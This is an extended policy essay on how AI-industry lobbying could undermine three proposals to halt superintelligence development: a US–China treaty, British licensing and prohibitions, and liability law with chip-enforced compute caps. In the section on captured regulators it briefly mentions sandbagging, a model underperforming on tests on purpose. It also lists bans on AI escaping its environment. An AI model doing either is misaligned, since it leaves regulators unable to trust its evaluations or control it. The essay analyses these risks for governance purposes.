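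The researchers also cite two cases in which the United States restricted private industry to carry out a treaty. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol to ban chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These cases show that Washington can bind its own firms to a treaty, but they are weak evidence about AI. Few chemical companies depended on nerve gas for their profits, and the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals could sell substitutes. The AI treaty would forbid the substitutes too, since it is meant to prevent better models. Scher and colleagues caution that precedent shows a measure is feasible, not that it will work.

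Most of the draft's defences are against other states. It singles out countries that stay outside the agreement and secret state-backed projects in countries that have joined. In their notes on how to revise the treaty, the researchers warn that overzealous officials might impose pointless restrictions on the public. The notes don't mention the risk that a government might quietly go easy on its own companies, which would be at least as dangerous. The researchers come closest when they say the agreement is "resilient to short-term pressures" to relax its limits, because any change needs consensus.

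These objections have a good answer. Scher and colleagues never claim to have a campaign plan. They want terms to be ready when leaders look for them, since a frightened government without a draft might sign something useless. Their paper doesn't have to explain what would bring leaders to that point, and it should be judged mainly on whether the terms would work if adopted. The staged path also gives officials something to do in the meantime.

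This reply covers the time before signature, but not the decades afterwards. The agreement has no end date, and the researchers want it to last until alignment research has a years-long record of success. A treaty that leaders sign when they are greatly alarmed has to last through long periods when their alarm has faded and firms still want the limits removed.

### Would understanding be enough?

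The argument that leaders who understand the danger will overrule industry is stronger than it first looks. Stigler thought it useless to preach to railroad regulators, who lost nothing personally if freight rates were unfair. But a president who believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction has a personal stake, as do the president's children. In this case, convincing officials of the facts might change their incentives as well as their opinions.

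But the people who run the AI companies seem to have understood the danger for years and have kept building. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and similar warnings from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. They explain that these men are stuck in a collective action problem. Each would prefer that nobody raced, but stopping alone would achieve nothing, and Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him.

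If that is right, developers might fight an American law and still accept a treaty that also binds their Chinese rivals. The fights of 2024 to 2026 don't test this, because none of the measures came with a matching Chinese limit. Such acceptance is a real possibility and would make the plan much easier to carry out.

The explanation fits developers that are afraid of losing the race, since they gain something when everyone stops, but it does not fit the rest of the industry. A chip maker sells fewer chips in a halt even if its competitors also sell fewer, and an investor who bought shares at a price that assumes rapid growth loses too. For example, a worldwide halt would hurt Andreessen Horowitz's AI investments at least as much as an American one.

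Another difficulty is that much lobbying aims to shape what officials understand. Agenda-setting topped the list of channels of industry influence in Wei and colleagues' interviews. Before leaders have grasped the risk, the industry will tell them that it is speculative, or that it is real but only American companies can be trusted to manage it. Scher and colleagues recommend regular confidential briefings from the laboratories so that officials know about important advances. Officials need that information, but they would then be learning how dangerous AI is partly from the companies that want to keep building it.

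Even a president who fully understands the danger needs two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty under the US Constitution, so 34 opponents can stop it. With 56 seats in the new Senate, the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican votes if every senator voted. A president could try to avoid this vote by signing an executive agreement instead. But the draft also requires each country to pass whatever laws it needs to punish forbidden research, and in the United States such a law would have to pass Congress, where it would need 60 votes in the Senate.

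If Washington will not adopt anything the leading AI firms strongly oppose, the treaty is blocked. Some of the preparation could still happen, because researchers outside government could test verification methods with satellite pictures, and officials could track chips if the firms didn't object. The first two stages might also go ahead, but none of these measures would stop a training run.

Lobbyists could also do serious harm to the treaty by delaying it, even if it eventually passed unchanged. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of three to four during a delay of 12 to 16 months, like the one the EU gave its high-risk rules, and by a factor of nine over two years. After those two years, the same cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit models that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, and the largest cluster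 that governments could safely leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to about two.

### If the firms capture Washington after signature

The United States might sign the treaty while its leaders are alarmed, and a later administration might want to do what the AI companies ask. The draft gives the treaty's Executive Council two initial members, the United States and China, and both must agree to every active decision. This makes the treaty much harder to weaken than a domestic law. Governor Hochul could rewrite the RAISE Act with New York's legislature, but a president who wanted to raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP would need China's agreement. China could also veto an exception for a favoured company.

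The consensus rule also protects a government that does not want to enforce the treaty. If China suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, it could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The council would have to approve the visit by consensus, so the United States could block it. Even after approval, the inspected country has a say in who the inspectors are, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. A formal finding that the United States had broken the agreement would also need American consent.

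The rules were different in an earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which gave the council 15 members and let it approve an inspection by majority vote. That version appears on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

| Question | Earlier draft | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
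| Who sits on the council? | 15 states, five of them permanent | The United States and China at first |
| Can Washington alone block an inspection? | No | Yes |
| Can Washington alone loosen the training cap? | No | No |
| Can Washington and Beijing loosen it together? | Only with a majority | Yes |

Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can act quickly and reflects who leads in AI. Those are fair reasons, and the great powers might never join a body that could outvote them. But the new design works badly if both governments want looser limits on their companies. They could raise the cap for the whole world at one meeting, and the other members could only make recommendations.

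A captured government could also weaken the treaty more quietly, by withholding consent or money. The council adopts the budget by consensus and its members fund it, so Washington could keep the technical body short of money. It could block a new director-general when a term ends, and it could veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including an order to pause a worrying training run. It could also refuse to tighten the cap. The director-general may lower the cap in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the council agrees. If the research ban slowed algorithmic progress to, say, 1.5-fold a year (an invented figure), the cap would have to fall by a factor of more than seven within five years to stay equally strict.

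### China as the enforcer

The main protection against all this is Chinese monitoring. Under the draft, each government uses its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered. Chinese inspectors would be present at American sites and could refuse to approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP. They could interview researchers, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

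The treaty relies partly on rival countries' intelligence services to detect violations, and no American law on AI does anything similar. A state regulator depends on companies for information and on politicians for its budget, and the industry can lobby both the regulator and the politicians. It has much less influence over Chinese intelligence officers, who have a strong reason to catch an American company cheating.

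The researchers think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could pass the 10^24 limit in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10^26, so a captured government could hide minor violations more easily than a frontier model.

Detecting a violation is also easier than stopping it. Article XII of the draft allows any member to take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The member should normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. As a last resort, it could use sabotage, seize chips or launch military strikes. The council reviews these actions only afterwards, so China would not need American permission to act.

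This threat might work against a small country, but China seems unlikely to risk nuclear war by bombing a data centre in Virginia, especially over a training run slightly above the limit. Cyberattacks and sanctions are more plausible. The bigger deterrent is probably that China could stop complying too. A president who took the danger seriously would care about that, but one who listened mainly to the AI companies might welcome it if those companies were confident of winning the race. The companies could also present any Chinese accusation as an attempt to hold America back, an argument they already use against rules at home.

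A country that openly leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. This would be disastrous for American cloud companies, which would lose the data centres where they run existing models. The rule could therefore lead part of the industry to support the treaty, since a cloud company with a profitable business in permitted AI would want its country to stay in so that it could keep its chips.

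That only works if the country leaving the treaty obeys its exit rules. A government that has decided to build superintelligence has little reason to destroy its chips first. The researchers admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also mention that the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, although that treaty had no end date either.

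### How long the treaty would have to last

Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up over the lifetime of such a treaty. Call the chance that it breaks down in any one year h. If h stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance that the treaty survives for T years is

(1 − h)^T.

With h = 3 percent and T = 20, this is 0.97^20, or about 54 percent.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 40 years |
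|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% | 30% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 13% |

These rates are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real rate. Three percent a year is about 11 percent for each four-year presidential term, which does not seem pessimistic for a treaty that a rich industry wants to end. The treaty would need a yearly risk of about half a percent to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 20 years.

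The real risk would also change over time. It might fall as people got used to the limits and investors put their money elsewhere. It might rise if chips and algorithms improved despite the restrictions, because a company would then gain more from each exemption. Bad years would probably cluster, since an administration that weakens enforcement in its first year is likely to do so again in its second. The calculation also counts only a complete breakdown, but a treaty could stay in force for decades with no inspections and no budget.

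While leaders are still frightened, negotiators could lower the risk by making the treaty harder to undermine. Scher and colleagues mention some ways to do this but leave them out of their draft. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its large clusters, or new chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. A later president who wanted to please the AI companies could not easily undo either measure. But the researchers think secure controls on chips would take another two to five years to develop. The United States would also have to let Beijing switch off American data centres. The firms would fight that clause harder than any other, and they would have a respectable national security argument.

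## A Narrow Path: persuaded legislators license and prohibit

*A Narrow Path* begins with national legislatures, whereas MIRI's treaty begins with two heads of state. Miotti and colleagues want legislatures to act immediately and on their own. ControlAI, the group behind the plan, tries to persuade legislators by explaining the danger to them one at a time.

This route gives industry more chances to exert influence than a treaty does, because a licensing system needs a majority in each parliament and then a long series of agency decisions.

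### From national laws to an international laboratory

The plan's first phase, Phase 0, sets out national laws and institutions meant to hold off superintelligence for 20 years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which compares several plans for a halt, describes the approach as "defense in depth". Developers would need licences above certain compute thresholds, separate rules would prohibit dangerous capabilities, and each system would need a safety justification.

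The next phase adds international bodies, including GUARD, which would be a joint laboratory for the most advanced AI. Private competitors would have to stop. Aguirre thinks a single international developer combined with categorical prohibitions would take even more political will than his own plan. A reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions to make industry more likely to accept it. That might work, but shareholders would want GUARD to grow quickly, and the plan is meant to slow this work down.

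A British licensing law would have to last twenty years and survive at least three general elections. No Parliament can bind the next one, so any government with a majority could loosen the law, and even a small risk of that each year adds up over two decades. MIRI's treaty has the same problem, but a US president who wanted looser limits would need China's consent.

### Three licences and four prohibitions

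ControlAI has turned the first phase into policy briefs for individual countries. The British brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes making the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023 to study advanced AI, an independent regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The regulator would issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
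|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a run above 10^25 FLOP | A detailed plan for limiting risks, with shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second | Hardware tracking and checks on who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Continued compliance, with automatic approval if capabilities do not rise significantly |

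The training licence threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten times MIRI's, so a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would break MIRI's ban but need no British training licence. The compute licence covers much smaller operators. A data centre just under its threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second, running at half its top speed, would need more than six years to perform 10^25 FLOP. A developer therefore could not easily avoid the training licence by using one unlicensed site, though it might still combine many of them.

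Four prohibitions apply even to models below the thresholds. AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments, or improve and develop other AI systems. Developers also may not build or release an "unbounded" AI, meaning one for which nobody can make a robust safety case (an evidence-backed argument that the system will not do certain dangerous things).

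An AI Security Board would define the thresholds and could order companies to shut down models. A Scientific Advisory Group would advise it on new capabilities and risks. In the brief, ControlAI does not explain who would appoint the members of either body or fund the regulator, and it does not mention lobbying. Even in a short brief, these omissions matter because ControlAI promises an independent regulator, and independence depends largely on appointments and funding.

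### Persuasion as a route to law

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out how the group hopes to get such laws passed. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform lawmakers, civil servants, journalists and everyone else who matters in the democratic process, and try to convince them to take a position. Under the plan, pressure for a treaty grows as more countries pass their own rules. ControlAI calls it a "massive failure of civic engagement" that nobody has genuinely tried this. Its *Designing the DIP* criticises existing plans as secretive, slow and undemocratic.

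In this theory, ignorance is the main obstacle, and for many legislators it probably is. Most members of Parliament have no AI laboratory in their constituency and have never had to vote on superintelligence, so they have little reason to resist a good argument. Asking them to take a public position is also sensible, because a politician who has openly backed binding rules suffers some political damage by quietly dropping them.

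*The Compendium*, a 2024 work on extinction risk by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, gives a less hopeful picture of governments than *A Narrow Path* does. Andrea Miotti co-wrote both. *The Compendium* opens by blaming the race on "ideologically motivated companies" that already have Big Tech's backing, and describes governments as joining later: "nation states are getting roped in too".

If that is right, a plan that relies on governments has to explain how they would regain their independence. Compensation like that MIRI proposes for chip owners could satisfy an investor, but probably not a founder who regards superintelligence as his life's work. A legislator who accepts the whole case for restraint may still belong to a party whose leaders want the companies' data centres.

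The Direct Institutional Plan does not address this problem. In it, ControlAI complains of fatalism, inaction and a pervasive belief that the gamble is inevitable, but does not ask who spreads that belief or benefits from it. The plan also has no step for responding when a company's lobbyist visits the same legislator after the briefing and argues the opposite.

Passing rules at home first makes that lobbyist's job easier. A country that follows ControlAI's order acts before its competitors, so its firms can argue that restraint only helps a rival, an argument they could not make under MIRI's treaty. Legislators could weaken this argument by writing a law that takes effect only once certain other countries have passed similar ones, but the British brief has no such clause. A British training licence would also do little about a training run in Texas, so Britain would bear costs without becoming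 much safer until the United States followed.

### The British test

ControlAI first tested its method in the British Parliament. In less than three months, over 20 parliamentarians from several parties, more than one in three of those it had briefed, publicly supported the campaign. The group has since expanded abroad. In Canada and Germany, with a single employee in each country, it increased the number of lawmakers briefed from about 50 to more than 100 within two months.

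The evaluation *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares ControlAI's recruitment of parliamentarians with eight other British campaigns and recommends further funding as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Besides signatures, the results it lists include two House of Lords debates in January 2026 and an amendment proposed in the Commons that March by members of several parties. The amendment would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in a catastrophic emergency.

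These results are impressive for a small organisation, but they have not produced a law on frontier AI. The government's AI update of September 7, 2026 lists no frontier AI bill.

The pilot's success rate would not be enough for a majority either. If ControlAI briefed all 650 members of the Commons and a third agreed, it would have about 217 supporters, 109 short of the 326 needed for a majority of the whole House. The true rate might be lower, since people who accept an early meeting are probably more sympathetic than average. It might also rise, because legislators follow their colleagues. A few ministers matter more than the number of supporters, because the government controls most of the time for debating bills and can usually rely on its own side's votes.

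Supporters have also agreed to much less than *A Narrow Path* requires. They recognise a risk of extinction and want binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A legislator can hold both views and still vote against a licensing system or a ban on AI that improves AI.

The gap is partly a matter of time, since new laws often take years. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, one of the eight campaigns in the evaluation, began in 2005, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. This precedent is encouraging for ControlAI, because the Big Ask also worked by winning over members of Parliament. But the act set emissions targets for the government and left most decisions about particular industries for later, whereas a training licence would bind particular companies from the start.

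Lack of time is a poorer explanation for inaction on promises that ministers had already made, since they needed little further briefing on those points. ControlAI points out that the government had promised to make AISI a statutory body, and that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory.

They may have wanted other things more. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as less cautious than the EU but more willing than the United States to address risks from AI. Such a government might value investment and good relations with Washington more than being first to pass a licensing law.

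Ministers can also find respectable advice against ControlAI's design. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI independent but keeping it out of regulation. One reasonable argument for this is that companies may show less to an agency that can punish them. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* proposes a milder option, in which Britain would properly enforce companies' existing commitments, including testing before deployment. If ministers had objected only to ControlAI's licences, they could have chosen something like that, but the September update contains no such bill.

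The evidence for industry influence is suggestive. At DSIT, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The ratio measures access, though, and a technology ministry would meet technology companies often whatever it thought of regulation. It is weaker evidence than Senator Gounardes' account of the pressure in New York. The government also has not published a frontier AI bill, so there are no successive drafts to check for changes that firms wanted.

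Government priorities are probably the best explanation, but they partly reflect the industry's structural power. This would be hard to change with briefings, because a minister could believe everything ControlAI says about extinction and still want AI companies to build data centres before the next election.

The British brief would also put the new regulator under DSIT, which is awkward because DSIT is the department with the 8.7 to 1 ratio.

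### How a captured regulator would handle a licence

Suppose Parliament passed ControlAI's law anyway, and a developer then wanted to train a model with 10^27 FLOP under a government reluctant to refuse the developer.

The board could begin by raising the training threshold from 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP. The developer would then need no training licence, and no member of Parliament would have voted for the change. Taking this power away from the board would make the rules harder to update, and rules based on training compute may quickly become out of date (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Parliament could let the board lower a threshold by itself but require a vote of members to raise one, so companies seeking a looser limit would have to persuade legislators in public.

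If the threshold stayed where it was, the developer would submit a plan for managing risks. ControlAI wants these plans to match the commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. This is a clever tactic, because companies would struggle to call their own promises unreasonable. It also gives a weak board an easy standard to apply, since the applicants helped set it.

The regulator would then need evidence about the model, and most of it would come from the developer. The developer knows which tests it ran and which results look bad, and it employs many of the people best qualified to sit on the Scientific Advisory Group. Even an honest developer's evidence could mislead. Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), a hackathon critique of *A Narrow Path*, raises the problem of sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could.

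ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes a partial remedy. The government would conduct the main examinations itself, accredit outside verifiers and eventually assign one verifier to each area of risk, so developers could no longer shop around for a lenient examiner. But this helps only if the officials who assign the verifiers are independent.

A deadline could also take the decision away from the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a frontier developer's blueprint in which the evaluator cannot block a deployment, and the company may release its model if the evaluator runs out of time. ControlAI proposes no such rule, but an amendment adding a deadline to its licensing law would look like a routine protection against bureaucracy. Cutting the agency's staff would then be enough to get models released, because the agency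 could not finish its reviews in time.

The fee funding that ControlAI suggests for the United States could make it even harder for an agency to refuse licences. If five developers each supplied a fifth of the budget, an agency that refused all their licences, as the plan asks, might lose most of its income.

Capture is a particular problem for defence in depth, which works best if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that licences, prohibitions and safety cases each have a 20 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if each fails only when the same regulator gives in to the same companies, all three fail together 20 percent of the time. The real figure would lie somewhere between, since some failures would be technical. Giving different layers to different bodies, with separate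 budgets and appointments, would bring the plan closer to the lower figure.

### Licences that protect the leaders

The leading companies themselves once advocated licensing. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to let an agency issue and revoke licences, and Microsoft soon published a plan for licensing highly capable models. Smaller companies and researchers worried that such a system would shut them out, according to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023).

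Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, although it supported enforceable standards and a dedicated regulator. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* went further and argued that the lobbying for licences could be seen as regulatory capture. It also described harms from having only a few providers. For example, if every employer screened applicants with the same AI tool, a candidate it rejected could be turned down for every job.

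These objections fit the proposals of 2023 better than they fit *A Narrow Path*. ControlAI would forbid the leading companies from building superintelligence at all, and a barrier against smaller rivals would not make up for that. The danger is that the prohibitions stop working while the licences remain, so that the leaders keep racing with official approval. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute raised a similar concern in The Verge's article *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, saying that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that lets companies carry on without facing real liability.

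### Prohibitions that leave less to judge

A captured regulator can do the most damage where the law relies on its judgment. The four prohibitions differ considerably in how much they rely on it. For comparison, *Taking control* (2023) proposed a flat worldwide cap on training compute, with case-by-case safety approval for dangerous projects below the cap.

| Rule | What the regulator must judge | An easy way to loosen it |
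|---|---|---|
| No unbounded AI | Whether a safety case is robust | Accept a weak case |
| No environmental breakout | Whether a system's access is "unsafe by design" | Find the access safe |
| No superintelligence | Whether a system surpasses people in general tasks | Choose tests that the system fails |
| No AIs improving AIs | Whether one AI helped to develop another | Treat the help as ordinary software |
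| Flat compute cap | How much computation a run used | Accept a false count |

The compute cap leaves regulators the least discretion. A court or a rival company can check a number much more easily than it can judge a safety case, and a regulator that ignored a 10^27 FLOP training run under a 10^25 cap would have to deny a measurable fact. Like MIRI's limit, however, the cap gradually becomes more permissive as algorithms improve.

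Of the four prohibitions, the ban on AIs that improve other AIs would probably hold up best. The plan limits it to systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, not software that people write by hand. This line is fairly clear and puts models like ChatGPT on the forbidden side. But developers already use such models to write code for their own research, so the rule would ban part of their daily work. starship006 found the plan's other conditions more reasonable than this one, and companies would surely agree.

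ControlAI faces a trade-off over how clearly to word a prohibition. A clear one is hard to weaken once it becomes law, so companies have a strong reason to block it before then. A vague one is easier to pass because both sides can hope to win the argument over its meaning later, but the companies will usually have more lawyers and better data for that argument.

Legislators can also protect a rule by choosing what happens while the regulator is not ready. The Institute for Security and Technology warns about a framework that could override state laws before the federal system can function. Delay would then leave developers with no working rules. By contrast, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill from Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules. A company that lobbied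 to deny the regulator funding would only prolong the pause. The industry's best chance would be to block the bill in the Senate, which would take 41 votes.

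## Keep the Future Human: liability law and limits enforced through chip makers

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* discusses industry opposition much more openly than MIRI or ControlAI do. Aguirre says AI companies "fight tooth-and-nail against any substantial regulation", and he expects industry to oppose any large-scale, enforceable rules. He observes that companies often say they want reasonable regulation but nearly always oppose the specific rules proposed, and he gives the example of SB 1047, which he considers quite light. He also accuses companies of using the rivalry with China to deflect regulation. Meta argued that America must secure its technological lead, but also that its most powerful models must be released openly, which would give them to America's rivals too.

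He also has doubts about governments, and in a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, he describes existing governance structures as slow to respond and "often captured by special interests".

But his policy chapter begins after the hardest political step. He asks readers to suppose that the desire to stop developing AGI and superintelligence is already "widespread and powerful", and then works out what governments could do. (He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts.) In a footnote, he says he expects this desire to come either from intense work by education and advocacy groups, which he hopes for, or from "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster".

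He says overwhelming majorities of the public want slower and more careful AI development, so by his account half of this condition already holds. The other half, the power to act on that desire, is missing. New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act despite its popularity, so a widespread desire can still lose to a small group that cares more.

### From lawsuits to compute caps

Aguirre would start with liability because regulation is too slow. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, and he thinks AGI may arrive sooner.

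In the United States, an injured person usually has to prove that a developer was at fault. Aguirre would impose strict liability for harm caused by any system that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, as the law already does for explosives and wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so every company responsible for the system would be liable, and the companies would have to divide the bill among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

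A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability through a safe harbour. The simplest way to qualify would be to leave out one of the three properties. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that only answers questions is not autonomous. Other safe harbours would cover systems that use at most a tenth of the computation his proposed caps allow, and systems with negligible expected harm. Companies would then have a financial reason to build these safer systems, which he calls Tool AI.

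If liability did not deter a company, a judge could issue an injunction ordering it to stop training or running a system that endangers the public. Licensing in five tiers would follow once a regulator existed.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly a safety case |
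| Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk and a permanent off switch |
| Above either compute cap | Prohibition | Prohibition |

Keep the Future Human would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and operation at 10^20 FLOP per second, and only an international agreement could lift these caps. The operating cap is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. That is generous, since the paper estimates that a model needs only 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person does. The training cap includes computation that developers might otherwise leave out, such as training a larger model that generated data for a smaller one.

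### Liability bills in Congress and the EU

The plan starts with liability because that should be quick to enact. Aguirre argues that developers are already liable for harm they cause, so a legislature could clarify the rules for the riskiest systems immediately, without detailed technical standards. He is right that such a law would be easier to draft than a licensing system, but it would still need a majority, and the companies that oppose licences have at least as much reason to oppose unlimited damages.

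Senators have tried several times to pass AI liability law since *Keep the Future Human* came out. In September 2025, Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm they cause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Claimants could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise or a product that was dangerous when sold. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the act would limit strict liability if a business using the system had made a major unauthorised change to it. Two more senators became co-sponsors in March 2026.

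The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill of nearly 300 pages that comes closer to Aguirre's design. It would expose developers to claims for negligence and strict liability, and would make a developer and a business using its system jointly and severally liable if both had contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

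In October, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Developers could face civil and criminal liability under the bill if they had reason to know their AI agents could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to block offenders, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A House Democrat also published draft legislation to make suing developers easier, Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

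These proposals have not moved quickly. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on nonconsensual intimate images. In September, Senate negotiators discussed requiring developers to show that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need two thirds of both chambers to override him.

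Most bills in Congress fail whatever their subject, so the lack of progress is weak evidence of industry influence. Liability may have better prospects than licensing. Durbin previewed the AI LEAD Act at a hearing where three parents testified about their children, and politicians find it hard to argue against such witnesses. But the parents support lawsuits over products that people already use, and they might not support strict liability for an AGI that nobody has built.

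The European Union had a similar experience. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped injured people prove fault, partly by giving them access to evidence. In February 2025, a few weeks before Aguirre published his essay, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive was milder than Aguirre's plan because it still required fault.

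The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which extends no-fault liability for defective products to software from December 2026. So legislatures can pass some forms of strict liability for AI. Under the directive, claimants must still prove the product was defective, which Aguirre's rule would not require.

### What liability can deter

Even the law Aguirre wants could fail to deter a company from taking a catastrophic risk. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion thinks a training run has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. The expected damage is $1 trillion. But the company cannot pay more than it has, so its expected bill is at most

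0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

If it expects to earn more than $10 billion from the run, it still has a financial reason to go ahead.

Aguirre says liability is ultimately not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risks. He wants personal liability because ordinary fines are too small to matter to AI companies. The threat of prison would probably deter executives more than a fine, but they could be punished only after a disaster, and only if the courts still worked.

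Injunctions are more useful because a judge can act before anyone is hurt. But the plaintiff would need evidence that a particular training run was dangerous, and the company would hold most of it. If only the federal attorney general could seek an injunction, a president friendly to the industry could prevent every case. The Hawley-Murphy bill avoids this problem by including state attorneys general, though only for hacking offences.

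A legislature or regulator could weaken the liability law most easily through its safe harbours. Aguirre would have groups of companies work with nonprofits and government agencies to develop the standards that define terms such as "weak", "narrow" and "passive". A company might argue that an agent running a research project is passive because an employee clicks "approve" once a day. If the standard classified such an agent as passive, strict liability would not apply to a system it was meant to cover.

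The safe harbour for low computation is harder to manipulate, because a developer has to supply a number. But its training limit, a tenth of the cap, is 10^26 FLOP, and Aguirre estimates that the leading models of early 2025 took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train. A developer of one of those models could have avoided strict liability if it also ran the model slowly enough. The law would therefore have been mild at first, which might have made it easier to pass.

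### Chip makers as enforcers

Aguirre relies on hardware to enforce the caps because only a few companies can produce it. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips. TSMC manufactures most of the chips, and a handful of companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them.

Each AI chip would hold a secret cryptographic key to prove its identity. A cluster able to perform 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s, would stop running unless a remote "governor" regularly gave it permission to continue. The governor would receive data on the cluster's activity and could approve another batch of computation. The company that sells the chips would be the governor by default, though several parties could share the role.

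This scheme has a political advantage over the other two proposals for restraint because its first two steps could be taken without Congress, where 41 senators or a committee chair could block a bill. In Aguirre's example, the US government first asks companies, on national security grounds, not to start any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Then, within about a year, an executive order or an existing agency requires companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and sets rules for chip makers. After that, the United States negotiates with China and other countries.

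In November 2026, the Commerce Department used its existing powers in a similar way. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in other countries' data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the new rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that would give a Chinese-owned company access to more computing power than about 750 H100s. Chip exporters, foundries and data centres must check who owns their customers. The threshold is close to Aguirre's cluster of 1,000 H100s, so a government can regulate computation at about this scale through a few suppliers.

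An executive order may also not outlast the president who signed it. Aguirre notes that the 2023 order on AI, which required some reporting of training runs, no longer applies. The November rule also formally rescinded a January 2025 rule on exports of AI chips, which the government had never enforced. In Aguirre's own example, the United States may lift its pause if other countries don't take similar steps, so a company that wanted to resume training would only have to persuade the president that China was cheating.

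Another problem is that the plan needs chip makers to cooperate. Aguirre says only a handful of large companies would have to do so, and he adds in a footnote that AI hardware is a relatively small part of the business for most of them, though not for Nvidia. In the quarter to July 26, 2026, data centres brought in $89 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue, or about 93 percent, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Google has a different conflict of interest, since it would have to enforce limits on chips it designs for training its own models.

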